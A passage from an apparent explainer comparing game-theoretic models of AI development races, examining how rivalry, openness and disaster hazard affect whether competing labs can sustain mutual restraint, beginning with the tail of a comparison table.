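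| Seeing rivals' progress helps restraint | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model | Armstrong and colleagues; *Strategic Preemption* |

A result that reverses when an assumption changes can still be useful, because it shows which fact to check. For example, whether extra rivals make each lab more reckless depends largely on whether a losing lab's system can cause a disaster, which engineers can investigate. Openness may help or not, depending partly on whether rivals can respond before someone wins.

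Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when one was built from the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized Armstrong and colleagues' model, so it is not very surprising that enmity has the same effect in both. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a more independent test because it has no finish line. Its closest equivalent to enmity is *β*, the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits. In the earlier example, the firms could pace together only if the hazard was above 0.5. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 lowers that threshold to 0.25.

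More harmful rivalry therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in this case, because each firm loses more in a mutual race and neither can get ahead by cheating when the other responds immediately. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the firms would also need to expect restraint from each other. But the claim that better relations always reduce the danger depends on a firm being able to win a prize before its rival can react.
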